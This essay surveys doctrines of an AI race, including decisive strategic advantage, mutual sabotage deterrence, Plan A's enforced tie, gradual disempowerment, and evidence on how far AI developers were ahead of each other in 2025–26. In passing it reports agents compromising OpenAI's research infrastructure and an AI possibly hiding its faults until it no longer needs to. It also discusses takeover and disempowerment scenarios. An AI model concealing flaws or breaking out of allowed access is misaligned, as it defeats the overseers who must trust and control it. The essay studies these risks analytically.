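Kastner's chief executive captures a state from within, but other writers of the same period expected states to want the lead for themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this outlook the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters think the first country with sufficiently advanced AI could disarm all the others while losing little itself, and then stop them from catching up. They also assume that people can keep the AI under control, unlike those who expect it to cause human extinction. Many of the paper's examples come from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

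### A lead of months

Aschenbrenner imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers completing decades of military research in a few years. He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much such a lead would matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

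Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion.

But the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them. A country that had just built a superintelligence would mostly have designs. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to close this gap within years, so his claim about months depends on methods that need less manufacturing. He suggested hacking that shuts down an opponent's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. The Gulf War is also a better example of winning a battle than of ruling a country, because it left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

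He argued that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. As an example of current missile defence, he noted that Israel and its allies had stopped 99 percent of an Iranian attack of about 300 missiles and drones. The remaining 1 percent is about three weapons, which would do limited damage with conventional warheads but could destroy three cities with nuclear ones. A disarming strike on a nuclear power would therefore have to work almost perfectly, and the attacker could never rehearse it against the real target.

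Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its systems, which a two-month lead would not allow. He dismissed a treaty as fanciful, because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other responded. He wanted the United States and its allies to pull clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on its AI. The United States made the Soviet Union a somewhat similar offer while it had a nuclear monopoly, and Stalin turned it down.

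He thought the United States could lose its lead to China. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, so it might build larger data centres. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, or a finished model. In his argument, the United States therefore still has to secure its lead, mostly by keeping its research secret. Like Drexler and Tegmark, he argued that power could become permanent once police and soldiers were replaced by machines that never mutiny. Amadori and colleagues raise the related problem that a state that won the race might not remain stable at home.

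### Rivals who threaten sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one country overwhelming power. They thought that if only one country had it, others might be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Spanish. But they expected other powers to anticipate this. If one state tried to dominate the rest through AI, its rivals could hack its training runs or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Each major power could do this to the others, so each would have a reason to hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

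In this account, concealment fails because rivals are watching, and their resistance is strong because they act before they fall too far behind. The front-runner may still accelerate and pull ahead, but it doesn't have time to turn its lead into weapons.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this could be stable if states took some precautions. They said states should make clear which steps would lead from a warning to an attack, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid attacking by mistake. They also proposed tracking AI chips, much as governments track the materials for nuclear weapons, because threats may not deter terrorists.

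Critics mostly doubt that a state would carry out the threat of sabotage. The victim might retaliate massively, and a research programme that gets slightly faster every week may offer no moment to act as obvious as a missile launch. However, a state that expects permanent subjugation would have less to lose, so the threat becomes more believable as the fear of a decisive strategic advantage grows. Sabotage also requires time, so governments might stop a takeoff that lasts a year but are unlikely to detect and stop one that lasts a week. Nobody knows how long sabotage would set back a large national programme.

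### Is being first enough?

American officials took up the language of racing. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind this policy:

- It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
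- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Another country is racing or probably will.

Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is worth less than this suggests. A country that neglects safety to reach AGI first could lose control of it, or provoke a rival into attacking before it gets there. Being first also may not let it dominate anyone. If these problems make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, the countries face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, in which each should hold back if it expects the other to.

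How bad it is to come second also depends on whether the race has a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, because no level of output ends the competition. If the first AGI does not bring domination, the losers can catch up later, and coming second is much less frightening.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026), a paper on international relations, reports several reasons other researchers have given why a lead might not be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Even brilliant designs also have to go through procurement and production before an army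 can use them, which takes time even if research does not.

A false belief in a decisive advantage could still start a war. Rendall and colleagues note that planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but AI capabilities are hard to measure, so two countries could each believe they would win. A country that feared for its nuclear deterrent might be quicker to use it in a crisis. It might also automate the decision to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. The other two dangers in the paper's title are that a rival overtakes the country that started the race, and that everyone loses control of the AI.

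These arguments are strongest if the race has not really begun. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American race could create the competitor it is meant to beat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible and add that a country can influence its opponent's choices through cooperation or carefully designed deterrence.

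### A lead that grows through the economy

A country might also pull ahead without a better model. The report *Decisive Economic Advantage* defines its title as a state of competition in which an early lead keeps compounding, so that a follower finds it harder and harder to restore the balance. Its author simulated a leader and a follower with three possible feedback loops:

- Better AI speeds up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion.
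- Widespread use of AI produces data that improves the AI, which leads to wider use.
- Income from AI pays for more computing power, which brings in more income. The author calls this the "hardware moat".

The author ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted how many led to a hundredfold income gap that was still growing. Between 40 and 60 percent did, depending on the length of the initial lead and how fast investment could adjust. The median time was about 10 years when an intelligence explosion drove the gap and about 14.5 years when accumulation drove it. A few of the intelligence explosion cases took only three years.

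These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions tested, not probabilities of real-world outcomes. The intelligence explosion also plays a bigger role in the results than the list of three loops suggests. In 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, AI was speeding up its own progress. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs, about 2 percent, reached that gap through accumulation alone, nearly all of them through the hardware moat.

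Followers did better with a weak response early than with a strong one late. In one test, the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its computing power once the leader's income was five times the follower's. This prevented a decisive outcome in over 90 percent of the accumulation cases but in only 12 percent of the intelligence explosions. So a government that misjudges which loop is operating may choose a policy with little chance of success.

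The model has only two blocs, with no allies or third countries, and it measures income rather than military power. A country a hundred times richer than its nuclear-armed rival would still have to worry about being bombed. The simulations add to the older stories by showing a slow route to a large income gap, in which the front-runner hides nothing and sells its technology.

### Plan A: letting everyone catch up

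AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the 2026 successor to *AI 2027*, describes how governments could prevent anyone from getting a decisive lead. Its authors offer it as a recommendation, not a forecast, though they intend the later events as predictions of what would follow if governments adopted the plan. They put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it did.

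The plan goes as follows:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. Without the deal, AI Futures Project writes, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.
2. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.
3. Companies publish all their AI research, which allows dozens of others around the world to reach the frontier.
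4. In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability, step by step.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they are very confident that the AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

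In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that China might agree to an enforced tie because it has the same fears about losing control and would gain from a tie, since it is behind. America's decision is harder to explain, since it gives up its lead. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario simply assumes America acts wisely and requires only the other countries to behave naturally.

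With the openness that the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that a researcher can run. Customers' conversations with AI systems would stay private. Plan A uses knowledge of rivals' capabilities to enforce an agreement, whereas in the 2013 race model that knowledge could tempt teams to cut corners.

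Inspectors could locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, but a cheating government could still secretly train a military AI on the rest. It could also read everybody else's published research while hiding its own, like the hoarder in Kokotajlo's 2019 model. But for every hidden chip, about 66 would be under inspection, and in *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports the group's calculation that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The plan has a deadline partly for this reason, and partly because better chips and algorithms may eventually make it possible to train a dangerous system on a computer of the size a university might own. Inspectors could not find every computer of that size.

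Economic growth could also reopen the gap. In Alexander's example, America grows by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent. If their economies start out equal, America's is nine times as large as China's after ten years and a hundred times as large after about 21. The scenario therefore limits each country to one doubling a year by rationing computing power.

### What happens if the deal breaks

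The world would keep building chips during a long pause. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal then collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go correspondingly faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this growing stock of chips to dry wood that a spark could ignite.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips would run only while China kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors described, except that both countries would deliberately make themselves vulnerable.

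Plan A could do harm if this mechanism failed. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have kept AI progress gradual without a deal, with a 10 percent risk of extinction. Forethought argues that the stored-up chips could cause a fast intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened. The value of Plan A therefore depends partly on how dangerous the race would have been without it.

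Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan is only half a deal because it details how to make computing power visible and destroy it, but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. The plan's brief account of that part is that if one party dislikes what another is doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it." Two governments that distrust each other could see everything and still disagree about whether an experiment was safe. They could punish violations by wrecking each other's data centres, but they would have no settled way to resolve ordinary disputes.

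### The other plans

The authors compare Plan A with four alternatives for the United States. The table uses the short labels from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), and its last column shows what each would mean for the front-runner's lead.

| Plan | Course | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slow down by agreement with China | Rivals catch up |
| B | Fight China | America tries to extend it by holding China back |
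| C | Burn the lead | The front-runner spends it on safety |
| D | Race to superintelligence | The front-runner tries to win with it |
| S | Shut it all down | Nobody can use it to build superintelligence |

*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) explains how Plan C might work. Companies that take alignment seriously would develop AI to just short of superintelligence, then pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful competitors lasted. During the pause they would use their most advanced systems for alignment research, and they would release a superintelligence just before the others could. The pause could last six months if one careful company were six months ahead, or two months if two careful companies were jointly two months ahead.

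Alexander writes that people in AI safety generally expected to need something like Plan C until about 2023, when a global pause began to look more achievable. He still wants Plan C as a fallback. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough, because a capable AI might hide its faults until it no longer needs to, and researchers may have to stop and restart several times. If he is right, using up a lead of two or six months would probably fail.

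Plan S would avoid the stockpile of chips if governments also dismantled the factories. But a hidden project could be more dangerous under a shutdown than under Plan A, because nobody would have strong, lawful AI to oppose it with.

### Little lead, yet sole control

The introduction to *AI 2040* says the winner of a race is unlikely to have "much of a lead", but it also warns that a tiny group, or one person, could control "the world's only army of superintelligences for some months". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if a competitor is three weeks behind, nobody will have the only such army for months.

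Part of the conflict disappears if we judge the length of a lead by what the winner wants to do with it. Three months is very little time to solve alignment if the work takes years, but it could be enough to seize power if takeoff is fast, because a small lead in time then becomes a large gap in capability.

The winner must convert that gap into power before the next superintelligence appears. This looks difficult against another great power. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China is three months behind, but its AI is still strong enough that the American AI prefers to bargain with it. A takeover at home might need less time. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a president could not use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in internal political struggles. A lead of a few months therefore seems more dangerous to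 the front-runner's own country than to its main rival.

Kokotajlo also objects to an oligopoly, in which a few chief executives each control a giant army of AI systems. This could happen without a long lead or a single winner, so the fear fits the forecast of a close race better than the image of one group with the world's only superintelligences does.

### Losing influence without a winner

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario with no single winner. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved steadily and no system ever tried to seize power.

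Economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they have always needed people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its output for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, this dependence ends. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

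Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder result, relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy, until nearly all economic activity serves the operations of AI systems. In the more extreme result, absolute disempowerment, those systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

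People could try to stop this by protecting their incomes through politics, but the companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. A country or company that held back would fall behind others. Because competition weakens resistance, this could happen without anyone hiding anything or winning a war. Making every AI obey its owner would not be enough either, since each owner would still have a reason to hand over more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

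The step from lost jobs to lost political power is the least certain. Some oil-rich governments need little tax from their citizens and give them little say, which supports the argument. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and remained one. Voters who still control the state when their wages disappear could secure a share of AI profits and keep their rights. It is less clear whether they could keep understanding and directing an economy that AI systems run.

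Plan A would test the view of Kulveit and colleagues that economic dependence on human work has kept governments responsive. By 2036 or 2037 in that scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live largely on a "citizens' dividend". The plan deals with the danger of a single winner by spreading power over many companies and countries, but it does not restore that dependence. *AI 2040* relies instead on public research, competition between similar AI products, and AI advisers that help voters judge policies.

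*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That progress depends on power stations, chip factories, investors and governments, all of which social turmoil could disrupt. People without wages would also buy less from the companies that replaced them, unless governments or other AI-run businesses made up the difference. People would have more time to organise against a slow loss of influence than against a weekend takeover, and they might do so while AI developers still needed their consent to build.

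## How large, secret and useful developers' leads were in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up their research with AI models that nobody outside each company could use, much as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Unlike OpenBrain, neither company had a clear lead over its main rival, and both published a good deal about their work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

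In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, finish research work without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the increase may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks also changed. Agents finished 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

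OpenAI's use of its agents grew faster than their success rate. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and by October $2,400. Those figures measure effort rather than results, and researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, though they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had warned in September that the tasks AI does worst would take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008 about partly automated factories.

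Some of the evidence about Anthropic comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had staff at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range as 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 with other ways of analysing the data included. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

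AI Futures Project turned these figures into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, roughly what 80 percent of the extra 0.9 would give. That speed-up put Anthropic five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

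Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result:

1. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
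2. Better algorithms need experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their output must rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps ten times the output.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, compared the result to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. The similar figures are encouraging but don't strongly confirm the result, because people are bad at judging their own productivity. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey to assess the risks of automated research.

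These numbers show a real feedback loop, but it is much slower than the Omega team's, whose AI goes through ten versions in a day. People at OpenAI and Anthropic still choose what to work on, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

### The same results, days apart

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation and explained in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October. On 23 November both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.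 Anthropic's came first, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

Anthropic had its algorithm for 3-SAT ten days before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI may have had one for longer. This strongly suggests that the two developers are close, but the order in which they publish is weak evidence of who had a result first.

Matching results also don't mean that the two companies' systems are equally strong. Two high jumpers can both clear 1.80 metres when their personal bests are 1.81 and 2.20, and a proof is a similar pass-or-fail test. One system might need a hundred times as much computing power as the other, or fail at a hundred problems for each one it solves, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check by computer, so systems that tie at it may not be equally good at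 running a business or planning a military campaign.

News of a result can also help followers. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), once people knew that the hypothesis was false, they knew which way to look, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's algorithm predates the announcement, so the news doesn't explain its result, but it could make other developers look closer to the front than they are.

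METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic was pulling ahead of other developers, but METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The gap between the leaders and the developers behind them is clearer. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1, about four months after OpenAI previewed its own, o1. If progress is now twice as fast, a lag of that length puts a follower twice as far behind as it did then. Even so, the close race between the leaders fits *AI 2040*'s prediction that nobody is likely to have much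 of a lead.

### What the companies kept to themselves

Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example of a model that its developer used internally before release. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access and release separately. Internal access began after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the company had the model to itself for less than five months. That head start could have been valuable. Tom's Hardware reported that, in a recurring test of how much each new model can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast.

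Anthropic published that result itself. The Omega team hides the existence of its AI, whereas real developers usually announce that they have something better internally but withhold the details. The details can matter a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably think progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

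Anthropic also told the public less than it told METR. In its August 2026 risk report, it said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative, especially since a doubling is part of the company's definition of dramatic acceleration.

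On 5 November, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility almost four months after 15 July. If progress were twice as fast as normal, developers would make more than seven months of normal progress in that time.

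Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic believed it knew things its rivals did not, but it doesn't show whether the company was right to worry or how valuable the information was.

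Going public makes this kind of secrecy harder, because a company has to tell investors things that the Omega team would have kept secret. In early November, Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

Secrets also get out without the owner's consent. In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced that a jury had convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The next month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Wei Dai suggested in 2019 selling only the use of an AI. That still protects the code, but the answers alone can help a competitor catch up.

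None of this amounts to stealing a leading model's weights, as happens in *AI 2027*. But Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the weights. AI agents are also a security threat. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the system that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

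### Fifty billion dollars a year

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026). That is about $137 million a day, more than the Omega team's daily income after three months. But OpenAI built up this revenue openly, over several years, by selling access to its models.

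OpenAI also spent far more than it earned. According to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026), it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. The Omega team more than doubles the money it spends on computing, but OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in, so it depended on investors, who can ask questions or stop funding it.

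Fifty billion dollars is less than 0.05 percent of world output. That much money can buy lobbyists and data centres, but it has not bought control of a government. Competitors also sell similar products, which limits what OpenAI can charge. This is close to what Christiano expected in 2014.

The models may have more direct uses. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the company's term for a very dangerous level of hacking ability. A project in one of the older stories would have used such a system to rob or disable its rivals. OpenAI instead moved its work on the model into more secure environments. This is OpenAI's own account, but it does show that a developer can have a capability without choosing to use it to gain power.

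Bostrom and Aschenbrenner also hoped that a front-runner could use its lead to stop and make its systems safer. OpenAI did this briefly in the summer of 2026, when it paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did not need an agreement with its rivals first, but Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who was ahead.

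OpenAI's data also show that restricting one model can speed up work on others. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power it gave to Astra in this kind of training fell by 59 percent. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. A leading developer that pauses its best model may still do almost as much research as before.

### Governments take notice

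By the autumn of 2026 governments could easily notice the leading project, though Bostrom had feared in 2014 that they might not do so in time. CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, which Reason criticised in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

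Some of the pressure came from the companies. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal that month. The leaders of a project to take over the world would be unlikely to invite this much attention, although a company that is ahead may benefit from rules that slow everyone equally.

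So far, governments have mostly asked questions. The FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, which lets it obtain documents but was not designed for deciding whether a company may build a superintelligence. The ban has not become law. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). The American government clearly has the power to stop a company whose offices and data centres are on its territory, but it is much less clear whether it would use that power in time, particularly if officials believed that China was close behind.

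### How far ahead is the leader?

Outsiders cannot tell from the companies' published figures who was ahead or by how much, because the figures measure different things. OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" meant that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by working time and relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

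Outsiders don't know how strong each company's unreleased models are, how long it has had them, or which of its methods rivals lack. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through.

Outsiders could become better able to judge developers' leads. Anthropic proposed public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it planned to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. If several developers reported the same measures, a widening gap between them would be easier to spot.

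A race that is close at today's speed might not stay close if research sped up. Suppose two companies start level, and one company's models double in capability every four months while the other's take five. After two years the faster company's models would be 2.3 times as capable as its rival's, giving it a strong commercial position but not much more. If research then became four times as fast at both companies, the same difference in pace would produce a 28-fold gap over the next two years. The record of 2025 and 2026 covers a period when AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at one company, so it doesn't show whether rivals would still keep up at ten or fifty times the old speed.
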